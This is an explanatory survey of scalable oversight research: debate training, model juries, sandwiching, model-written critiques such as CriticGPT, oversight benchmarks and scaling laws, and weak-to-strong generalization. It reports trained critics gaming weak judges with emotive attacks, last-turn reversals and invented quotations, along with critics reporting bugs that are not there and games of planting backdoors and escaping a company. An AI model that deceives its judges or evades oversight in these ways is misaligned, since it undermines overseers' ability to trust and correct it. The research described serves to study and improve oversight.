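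Two further experiments help explain why persuasion is hard to control. In the first, the team trained a critic on the true answers. It learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. In the second, the team trained on a fifth of the problems. Skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. The team's explanation is that each problem needs its own mathematics, whereas one trick may fool the judge on all of them.

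### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

Another team, whose experiment *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes as concurrent work, trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with a much smaller Llama model as judge. The proposer became more accurate, ending up between the results of training without a critic and training on true answers. But after about 50 steps of training with the longer debates, the judge became much worse at assessing solutions, mainly because it rejected more and more correct ones.

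The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it first said that the solution appeared correct, then condemned it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. This also misled a stronger judge, though more slowly and less. This is an extreme case of the last-speaker advantage that Kovařík and Carey had suggested watching for.

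A proposer can learn from a judge who rejects most of its correct solutions, because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones, the correct ones still receive a higher reward on average, so the proposer still learns to produce them. The judge's verdicts can therefore remain useful for training even after they become almost useless for deciding whether a particular solution is correct.

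The published plots came from a single random seed, and the team spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. The DeepMind team also notes that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and thinks this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. These differences may explain why one team emphasises less reward hacking and the other found more. The DeepMind team's critic would probably have done something similar without a word limit.

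### Does the critic need training?

If trained critics learn to bluff, a developer might prefer a critic that is prompted but not trained. Arcadia Alignment tested this idea in 2026 without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored the results. The researchers then simulated training by favouring the highest-scoring solutions or critiques.

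Their method, best-of-n, draws n solutions at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest score. If there are N solutions and r is a solution's rank, with 1 as the worst, the chance of selecting it is (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ. The best of 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Raising n for only one player shows which player's improvement matters.

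On programming tasks, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, but choosing the most effective critiques made no measurable difference to the solutions' accuracy. A rebuttal helped with programming and with puzzles about coloured grids, but hurt on formal proofs.

The DeepMind team reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its preliminary trials, critics that didn't train alongside the proposer gave results equal to or worse than using no critic. The findings may differ because choosing among ten samples applies only mild optimization pressure, whereas over a long training run a proposer could learn which errors an unchanging critic misses. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't find tricks that work across many questions, and that its 28 main questions may have been too few, or too easy, to show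 a small benefit from better critics.

### Judge errors and juries

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote among several judges might correct for one judge's biases. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

*SLMJury* (2026), which studies language models as judges, gives a formula for panels whose errors are partly correlated. If each of K judges is wrong with probability ε, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K. For five judges who are each wrong 20% of the time, this is 0.032 if their errors are independent, 0.096 if ρ is 0.5, and 0.16 if ρ is 1, the same as for a single judge.

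Real models seem to be near the bad end of this range. Ten panels drawn from the study's five best judges were right between 88.8% and 89.6% of the time, while the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. Letting the judges discuss their verdicts made the results worse, because a confident judge who was wrong could talk another out of the right answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instead prompts each model juror to vote independently, which avoids this problem but can't remove mistakes that the jurors share from the start.

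Disagreement among jurors doesn't show that a jury is judging accurately. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of models was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The researchers couldn't tell which verdicts were right, so they didn't rely on the jury for their main findings.

Training makes shared errors more important, because a debater can learn to exploit a mistake that most of the jury makes every time, but not a judge's random slips, which follow no pattern. If every juror thinks 87 is prime, a larger jury only makes the wrong verdict more certain. The eight votes in the DeepMind experiment had the same limitation because they all came from one judge. They made the reward less noisy but couldn't correct the judge's consistent preference for long critiques.

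A judge's bias is easier to overcome if it affects only the judge's starting belief. In one of Kovařík and Carey's models, each argument is an independent piece of evidence that multiplies the odds of a claim. If the judge should start at even odds but instead starts 90% sure of the false answer, the honest debater has to overcome odds of nine to one, which takes four extra arguments if each one doubles the odds in favour of the truth. A judge who gives too much weight to a certain kind of argument is a bigger problem, because a debater can use that kind of argument again and again.

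Irving (2025) discussed the theory of such errors in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. In a comment, Wei Dai asked how to choose a value for ε, the allowance for error. Researchers can measure a judge's error rate in experiments where the answers are known, but they would have to assume one for the questions that debate is meant to settle.

### How the predictions have fared

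In both mathematics experiments, the critic learned to win in ways that had little to do with the truth, as pessimists had expected. Neither an equally able opponent nor an instruction to be honest prevented this. The result contradicts the hope that training would lead both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they could.

So far, though, the pessimists have been wrong about the answers. In both experiments, training with a critic made the proposer more accurate than training on the judge's verdicts alone, except when the judge was already nearly perfect. The proposer's accuracy matters more in practice, because users would normally see only its answer. Proponents can also fairly attribute some of the critics' worst behaviour to the rules. A critic that must always argue for rejection cannot win honestly when the solution is correct, whereas Irving and colleagues wanted debaters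 to be free to agree.

That defence doesn't remove every danger. In the DeepMind experiment, the proposer and critic were the same model with different prompts, so the model that learned to solve problems also learned to quibble and, with a weak judge, to make up quotations. The team left the effects of debate training on deception and sycophancy for later work. It also expects judges to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions, which have no final answer to check.

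## Sandwiching and model-written critiques as measures of progress

The mathematics experiments could measure how well debate worked because a program could check the final answers. Nobody has such a program for tasks like giving health advice. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to test oversight on these tasks while some people can still tell good work from bad.

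### A model between two groups of people

Cotra's main example was GPT-3, which was trained on far more text about illness than most Reddit users have read. But when someone asked it for advice, it tended to write what a random internet user might write. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell when they had succeeded.

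She called her design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. Researchers first train a model with feedback from experts, to see how well it can do. A group of non-experts then tries to get the same performance without the experts' help. People who can't program might train a coding model, for example, or people who speak only English might train a model to translate into French. They can split up the task, hold debates or ask the model to explain technical terms. At the end, the experts grade the result.

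Cotra hoped this would let alignment researchers work more like engineers, who build prototypes and learn from their failures. Researchers would learn practical skills, such as how to choose raters and combine their judgements, and they could test proposals like amplification on real tasks. Funders could easily see whether a project had made progress. Cotra also thought the work could employ many more people than theoretical research, since a good software engineer might retrain for it in 6 to 12 months.

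She conceded that sandwiching doesn't directly address a model that behaves well during training and turns against people later, though she expected researchers to encounter milder versions of this problem first. A critic of the proposal worried more broadly that any project graded only by human feedback will produce work that looks good to people without being good. Sandwiching reduces this risk by using better graders, but it can't reveal mistakes that the experts also miss.

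### Exam questions and a five-minute story

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic ran the first test of the design, in a simplified form. Non-experts answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories that debate researchers also used. In this study, participants had only five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

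| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering at once | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted group vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points or more above both the model alone and people alone. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On MMLU, some asked whether each possible answer was true or false, restarting the conversation each time so that the model couldn't stay consistent with its earlier answers. On QuALITY, they asked the model for quotations and looked for them in the story.

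The experiment was easier than Cotra's design in several ways. Participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Unlike real supervisors, participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which tactics worked. This feedback doesn't seem to have helped much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

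The numbers also come from very few people. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each task and left out the best one in each group. Without help, these two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, better than the model, so they didn't fit the role of non-expert. But Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out made it harder to see when the model's help is useless.

### Why beating both is not enough

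A person and a model can do better together than either does alone, even if the person can't supervise the model. If the person is good at history and the model is good at chemistry, they can do well on a mixed exam by splitting the questions by subject, but the person still can't tell whether the chemistry answers are right. Matching the experts is a harder test because the person has to catch the mistakes an expert would have caught.

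On MMLU, the model's best score on its own was 24.4 points below the estimated score for experts. People working with the model closed 9.8 of those points, or 40% of the gap. If the baseline is instead the score of people working alone, the same result closes 55% of the gap. This is the same kind of calculation as performance gap recovered, and it depends just as much on the choice of baseline.

If a developer used the participants' MMLU answers as training labels, about a quarter of the labels would be wrong. Keeping only the answers participants were most confident in wouldn't fix this. Working with the model raised their average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy. The group vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, but it was right on only 81% of them. Participants sometimes believed the model's plausible but false claims because they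 didn't know enough to check them.

The expert figures are rough too. The MMLU figure is a guess by the test's creators at how a committee of experts would score. The QuALITY figure comes from people whose only advantage was unlimited time to read the story.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

Bowman and colleagues left each person to work out how to question the model. Earlier that year, OpenAI had tried a more specific kind of help, in which the model points out flaws in a piece of work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. People looked for flaws in summaries, either unaided or with eight critiques from the model.

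People found about 50% more flaws when they had the critiques. They found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Many of the extra flaws were minor, and some were nitpicks.

Model-written critiques might lead people to accept complaints that are wrong, so Saunders and colleagues asked some writers to hide a flaw in a summary and record what it was. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers judged 71% of people's critiques valid when they had help and 73% when they didn't, so the help had not made people noticeably more likely to accept wrong complaints.

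The task was not very hard, however. People needed at most about ten minutes and could read the whole text, so the experiment shows that critiques can make a capable reader more thorough. It provides less evidence about whether critiques help someone who couldn't do the task at all.

### What a model can detect but not explain

A critique only helps if the model can put the problem into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models could detect flaws that they couldn't describe. They had a model write two answers and chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious problem.

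If answers chosen by the model's own estimate are better than those chosen through its critiques, the model can detect problems that its critiques don't convey. For example, if the first group beats a fresh answer 62% of the time and the second does so 57% of the time, the gap is five percentage points. Choosing at random would give 50%, and always choosing the better of two answers would give 75%.

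The gap was positive on summaries and a kind of logic puzzle, but negative on addition and reading-comprehension questions. On summaries, it stayed about the same as models became more capable. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, which were harder to criticise, but their explanations came no closer to what they could detect.

The gap is an imperfect measure of hidden knowledge. A model might have learned to associate a particular writer's style with frequent mistakes, without detecting any in the summary at hand. The second method also has an advantage because a person checks the critiques and can throw out bad ones. Even so, the result matters for debate, because a judge can't use a flaw that neither debater can describe.

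### Critics of code, and the bugs they invent

Two years later, OpenAI moved from summaries to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. Paid reviewers first added subtle bugs to the code and recorded their changes. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The reviewers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning.

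CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but they made fewer comments than the model and sometimes didn't know the libraries involved. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but contained more false claims. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and changing how much weight they gave to the number of problems listed in each, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training. A critic that finds eight of ten bugs and reports four nonexistent ones may be worse than one that finds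 six and reports no false ones, if each false alarm takes an hour to rule out or leads someone to "correct" working code.

People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they acted mainly as a filter. This works only if people can tell an invented bug from a real one. Filtering would be much harder with the critics in the later debate experiments, which learned to win over a judge with quibbles and made-up quotations.

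CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic objected to one of these answers, people who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious. A second rater without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

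McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better-trained models but didn't test this, because it would have meant running the whole training process with and without critics. They noted that critics might remove some human biases and introduce new ones, which a model could learn to exploit.

### Scores that cannot be ranked

By 2026 researchers had many positive results, but they had measured different things.

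| Study | Task | Why the supervisor needed help | Compared with | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Exam and story questions | Too little knowledge or time | The person alone and the model alone | The person's accuracy |
| Saunders and colleagues | Summaries | Easy to overlook flaws | People without critiques | Flaws found |
| McAleese and colleagues | Code | Hard-to-find bugs | Human reviewers | Planted bugs caught |
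| Khan and colleagues | Story questions | Couldn't see the story | Consultancy and no help | The judge's accuracy |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Code and grid puzzles | Judge was a weaker model | Open consultancy | The judge's macro-F1 |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Mathematics | Judge was a weaker model | Training without a critic | The trained model's accuracy |

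Khan and colleagues' debates raised accuracy by 28 points, while debate training in mathematics raised it by about two. These gains aren't directly comparable because they measure different things against different baselines. The 28 points are the improvement in a judge who knew nothing about a story and then heard both sides' evidence. The mathematics gain is in how well a model solved problems after thousands of training examples, compared with a model whose training had also worked fairly well at its peak.

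Even studies of the same method are hard to compare. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that a single critique gives most of debate's benefit, but it doesn't try to fully reconcile its results with earlier ones because the protocols, tasks and judges were too different. It also found that most of the available tests either were too easy for current models or had unreliable answer keys.

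As far as outsiders can tell, Cotra's hope for practical know-how has fared no better at the leading companies. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

Two groups proposed common measures in April 2025. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argued that researchers should stop comparing methods by the judge's accuracy, because a judge who accepts every answer can score well if the adviser is usually right.

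The agent score difference is a proposed measure of how much better an adviser does by telling the truth. Researchers run the method twice on each question, with the adviser arguing for the right answer in the first run and a wrong answer in the second. The difference is log p₁ − log p₂, where p₁ is the probability the judge assigns to the right answer in the first run and p₂ is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer in the second. If the judge believes the honest adviser with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything assigns a probability of 1 in both runs, so the difference is 0 and the adviser has no reason to be honest.

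This makes it possible to compare a debate with a consultancy without assuming how often the consultant lies. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried it on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and some of the advisers using a calculator. Their variant of the score equals twice the difference between p₁ and p₂, so its maximum is 2.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
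| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate performed best, but it was only slightly better than the judge alone, and the judge could already answer most of these questions. The poor result for consultancy is more striking. An adviser who made a single argument did far less damage than one who answered the judge's questions, so conversation seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

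One weakness of the score is that researchers have to tell a model to lie and then assume it lies about as well as a truly deceptive model would. The score is also an average, so a method that rewards honesty on most questions may score well and still reward a rare, very harmful lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at the worst scores.

### Success rates at a given gap in ability

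In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly oversight fails as the supervised system grows more capable than its supervisor. They had language models play four adversarial games. These were debate, the party game Mafia, a game in which one model hides a backdoor in a program and another looks for it, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company.

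The researchers gave each model an Elo rating for each side of each game and compared these with its rating on Chatbot Arena, which reflects how often people prefer its answers to another model's. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model plays as well as the game allows. The slopes differed between games. More capable models were much better at planting backdoors but hardly better at finding them. In debate, more capable models were better judges, but they were no harder to judge as debaters.

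Engels and colleagues used these lines to estimate how well a chain of supervisors would work, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For example, if each of four small steps succeeds 80% of the time, the chain succeeds 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the time, which is better than a single large step that succeeds 30% of the time. If each small step succeeded only 70% of the time, the chain would succeed about 24% of the time, and the single large step would be better.

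They reported results for a total gap of 400 points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time.

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors | 10.0% |
| Preventing escape | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate is the highest in the table, but it is only 1.7 points above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so the table can't show which method is the best form of oversight.

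The percentages are also extrapolated from simple games in which researchers told the models to misbehave. The approach is still useful because it requires researchers to state how large the gap was when a method worked. But neither proposal had become standard by 2026. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported macro-F1, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers.

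### When the experts fall behind

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model. Once the model overtakes them, their grades become misleading. If experts are right 90% of the time, flawless answers will agree with them only 90% of the time, while a model that copies all their mistakes will get a perfect score. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as a basic difficulty in testing oversight, since the tasks that need oversight are by definition ones that people struggle to evaluate. It also raises the question of what a supervisor should do when a system trained under such oversight seems to be misbehaving, because the supervisor may have failed to understand it.

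Planted errors are one replacement for expert grades. McAleese and colleagues needed them because their critic found bugs that the human reviewers missed, so the human reviews couldn't serve as an answer key. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends a similar procedure for testing AI judgement in science. Researchers introduce one known error into a verified piece of work, then compare what the AI finds when asked a neutral question with what it finds when told to look for mistakes. However, people can plant only errors they can think of, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that their planted bugs were quite different from the ones models make naturally.

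Researchers can also use problems whose answers a program can check, as in the mathematics and coding experiments. This works no matter how capable the model becomes, but only on tasks that don't require human judges. A model may also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

Forecasts can be graded against what actually happens. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested predictions about A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different users to see which does better. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience judged 50 of these tests and were right 48.5% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50, and they did no better when they were confident. An AI judge that could decline to answer did better than chance on the half of cases it chose to answer. If the researchers had used the practitioners' answers as the standard,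 they would have graded the AI against judgments no more accurate than chance. The study is small, and many outcomes take far longer to observe than those of an A/B test. Cotra also warned that a sufficiently capable system might tamper with the cameras and sensors people use to measure outcomes.

Cotra suggested another test for models that are more capable than any human. Researchers could give the same help to two groups, such as hedge-fund analysts and people who know nothing about finance, and have each group train a model to pick stocks. If the help makes up for missing expertise, the two models should behave alike, so a difference would show that the method was falling short. Similar behavior would be harder to interpret, because the same misleading argument might have convinced both groups.

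## Weak-to-strong generalization: the 2023 experiments

Sandwiching needs people who know less than a model and people who know more. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues replaced the first group with a small language model and the second with answer keys. The small model supervised a much larger one, as a human would supervise a superhuman system. The researchers didn't have to recruit anyone, so they could quickly repeat the experiment with many pairs of models and on any task with known answers.

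### A small model as the supervisor

All the language models came from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest had taken about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. They were base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. For each task, the researchers did the following:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for part of the data. (Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task.) This model was the weak supervisor.
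2. The weak supervisor labelled the rest of the data.
3. They fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. Its score was the strong ceiling.

In a talk that week, Burns described conflicting intuitions about what would happen. The student's training rewards it for predicting the supervisor's labels, so it might copy the supervisor's mistakes too. But a model that can write complicated code, for example, probably also has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, and even poor labels might elicit that knowledge.

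Suppose a large model is trained to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative, using labels from a small model that often misreads sarcasm. The large model may already be able to distinguish praise from complaint, even in sarcastic reviews. That distinction fits most of the labels and may be easier to learn than the small model's exact pattern of errors. If so, the large model will classify reviews more accurately than the small model that supervised it, which is called weak-to-strong generalization.

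### Measuring the gap

Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

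PGR is unstable when the supervisor and the ceiling model have similar scores. If they score 60% and 62%, a student that scores 61% has a PGR of 50%, and one that scores 61.5% has a PGR of 75%. On a 200-question test, those two students differ by one answer. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a real example from tests with a model called DeepSeek-Math. The supervisor scored 11.4% and the ceiling model 19.6%. Students trained with variants of one method scored from 12.0% to 21.8%, which gave PGRs from 7% to 127%. A PGR above 100% means that the student outscored the ceiling model.

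*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out that PGR is meaningless if the supervisor outscores the ceiling model. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) mostly reports plain accuracy because differences in PGR between supervisors turned out to be uninformative.

A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student, either. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues trained two image classifiers on labels from AlexNet, an older model that was right 56.6% of the time. The less capable student reached 60.7% accuracy, a PGR of 58%. The more capable one reached 64.2%, but its PGR was only 42% because its ceiling was much higher.

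### Three kinds of task

In the main experiments, students almost always outperformed their supervisors after plain fine-tuning on the weak labels. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the task, as did the method that helped most.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Best method | PGR with that method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, largest gap between models | About 25% | Confidence loss | Nearly 80% |
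| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, up to about 40% or more across small gaps | Bootstrapping | Higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | About 10% | Generative fine-tuning | 10 to 20 points higher |

### Language tasks and the confidence loss

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. The researchers turned them into yes-or-no questions that a guess would get right half the time. Recovery rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The paper's introduction gives "about half" as typical when a model at the level of GPT-2, released in 2019, supervises GPT-4, but in the more detailed results the median for the smallest supervisor is about 25%.

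Part of the gap remained because students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every example once. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched the weak labels. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which a real supervisor wouldn't have.

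The auxiliary confidence loss is a way to make the student copy less. In training, a loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from a target, and the model changes to reduce it. With plain fine-tuning, the target is the supervisor's probability that the answer is "yes". The confidence loss mixes in the student's own opinion, rounded to 0 or 1:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's rounded answer

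Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 30%. For the largest students, α rose to 0.75, which makes the target 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so the student still favours "yes". α starts at 0 and reaches its full value a fifth of the way through training, so the student learns the task from the labels before its own predictions count for much.

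This formula does not check whether the student is right. It helps if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree, and otherwise it entrenches the student's errors. According to Burns, it improved results on about three quarters of the language tasks. Tuning the method to the test probably does not explain all of the gain, because although the researchers checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

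The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small. It also had little effect or did some harm on datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels. To stop the student from drifting towards one answer, the method rounds exactly half of the student's predictions in each batch up to "yes", which is practical only when there are few possible answers.

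The knowledge needed for the language tasks may also have been unusually easy to elicit from a large model. On many of the tasks, the largest models did about as well when prompted with five correctly labelled examples as when fine-tuned on correct labels. They did worse when the five examples were weakly labelled, and fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally beat prompting with weak labels. Still, tasks on which a short prompt elicits much of what a model knows are an easy test for a method meant to elicit hidden knowledge.

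### Chess and bootstrapping

In the chess puzzles, the model read the moves of a game and had to give the best next move. Recovery fell as the student got larger, the reverse of the trend on the language tasks. The models had already seen games between fairly strong players before fine-tuning, and some students with very weak supervisors ended up worse at the puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning.

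Plain fine-tuning worked much better when the two models were close in size, so Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, which crosses a large gap in several small steps. The smallest model labels puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a still larger one. They used two models between the first supervisor and the final student. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising as students grew, instead of levelling off as it did with plain fine-tuning.

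Bootstrapping is useful only if several small steps work better than one large step. On the language tasks, recovery held steady or rose as the gap between supervisor and student widened. Preliminary trials of bootstrapping brought only small improvements on these tasks and none on reward modelling.

### Reward modelling, the hardest case

Reward modelling is the setting closest to practice, because companies use reward models to train chatbots. The student had to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's comparison data for ChatGPT.

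Recovery was poor, almost never exceeding 20% even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. At the typical recovery of 10%, if the supervisor correctly predicted people's preferences 60% of the time and the ceiling model 75%, the student would be correct 61.5% of the time. The confidence loss, which worked well on the language tasks, did not work on these data.

Generative fine-tuning, an extra round of training before the student sees any weak labels, helped. In this round, the student learns to predict the text of the conversations and of all the candidate answers, without seeing which answers people preferred. Earlier research had found that a model trained to predict online reviews develops a clear internal representation of whether a review is positive. The researchers hoped that training on chatbot answers would likewise give the student a clearer representation of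 their quality.

Generative fine-tuning raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model had the same extra training. PGR reached 30% to 40% when the researchers also stopped training at the best point, which again required the correct labels to identify. Some of the gain may have come from the text itself, since people or stronger models may have written some of the answers. The researchers left tests on other tasks to future work.

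The "correct" labels in reward modelling are the choices of human raters, so even a perfect score couldn't show that a student model does better than human judgement. The same limit applies to expert grades in sandwiching.

The researchers trained a reward model but did not use it to train a chatbot. This matters because a model can learn over a long training run to exploit errors that look minor beforehand, as the debate experiments in mathematics later showed. Leike, a co-author, acknowledged in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that the team had not yet studied how robust a reward model trained this way would be.

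Progress since then has also come more easily in small experiments. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on small open models, compared with 0.23 for human researchers, but the agents' most effective method made no significant difference on a production model.

### Two differences from the real problem

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiments might be easier than supervising a superhuman model.

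One difference between these experiments and human supervision of a superhuman model is that human mistakes may be easier to imitate than a small model's. A superhuman model trained on vast amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people say, even when they are wrong. Predicting the rater might then be the simplest way to fit the rater's labels. The students in these experiments had no comparable exposure to small models' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although all were trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels.

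The researchers tested an extreme version of this worry on the language tasks. They added the supervisor's verdict to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could easily copy it. The labels were no less accurate than before, but average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

At the other extreme, they replaced the supervisor's mistakes on a set of science questions with the same number of random ones. The student couldn't predict these, and it became much more accurate than its labels. A supervisor's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the student will do unless one also knows how predictable the errors are. EleutherAI likewise notes that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not becoming too good at fitting its labels.

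The other difference is that the models' training text already contained human-level answers. It very probably included questions much like those in the science dataset, with answers from people who knew the subject. The weak labels may only have drawn out knowledge the student already had. Nobody has written down superhuman answers, so a superhuman model would have had to work them out for itself, and such knowledge may be harder to draw out.

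The AlexNet experiment partly tested this. Its two students had learned from unlabeled pictures and had never seen anyone classify one, yet they still outperformed their supervisor. So the effect doesn't require a student that has already seen the answers. But the pictures showed things that people can name, so the experiment doesn't show whether weak labels can draw out something no person knows.

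### What OpenAI concluded and what the press reported

Burns and colleagues found it encouraging that simple changes could help so much, but none of their methods worked in every setting. They wrote that plain training on human feedback "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work".

In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues shifted the emphasis, writing that a GPT-2-level model can "elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities" and that training on human feedback "could" scale poorly. The claim about GPT-4 fits the 80% recovered on yes-or-no language questions, but answering such questions is a small part of what GPT-4 could do. The claim doesn't fit the results on ChatGPT preferences, as they admit further down.

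News reports overstated the results. The team had not built the tools described in the headline of Gizmodo's *Ilya Sutskever's Team at OpenAI Built Tools to Control a Superhuman AI*. The article also reported that supervision by small models had in several cases led to higher accuracy than human training. The paper's closest comparison was with training on correct labels, which usually gave much better results than training on labels from weak models.

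BGR's *OpenAI's Plan To Prevent Superintelligent AI From Going Rogue Might Actually Work* quoted *MIT Technology Review* as saying that GPT-4 trained by GPT-2 did "20% to 70% better than GPT-2" on language tasks. This looks like a misreading of performance gap recovered (PGR). If GPT-2 scored 60%, a score 70% better would be 102%, which is impossible. Recovering 70% of the gap between 60% and a ceiling of 90% gives 81%.

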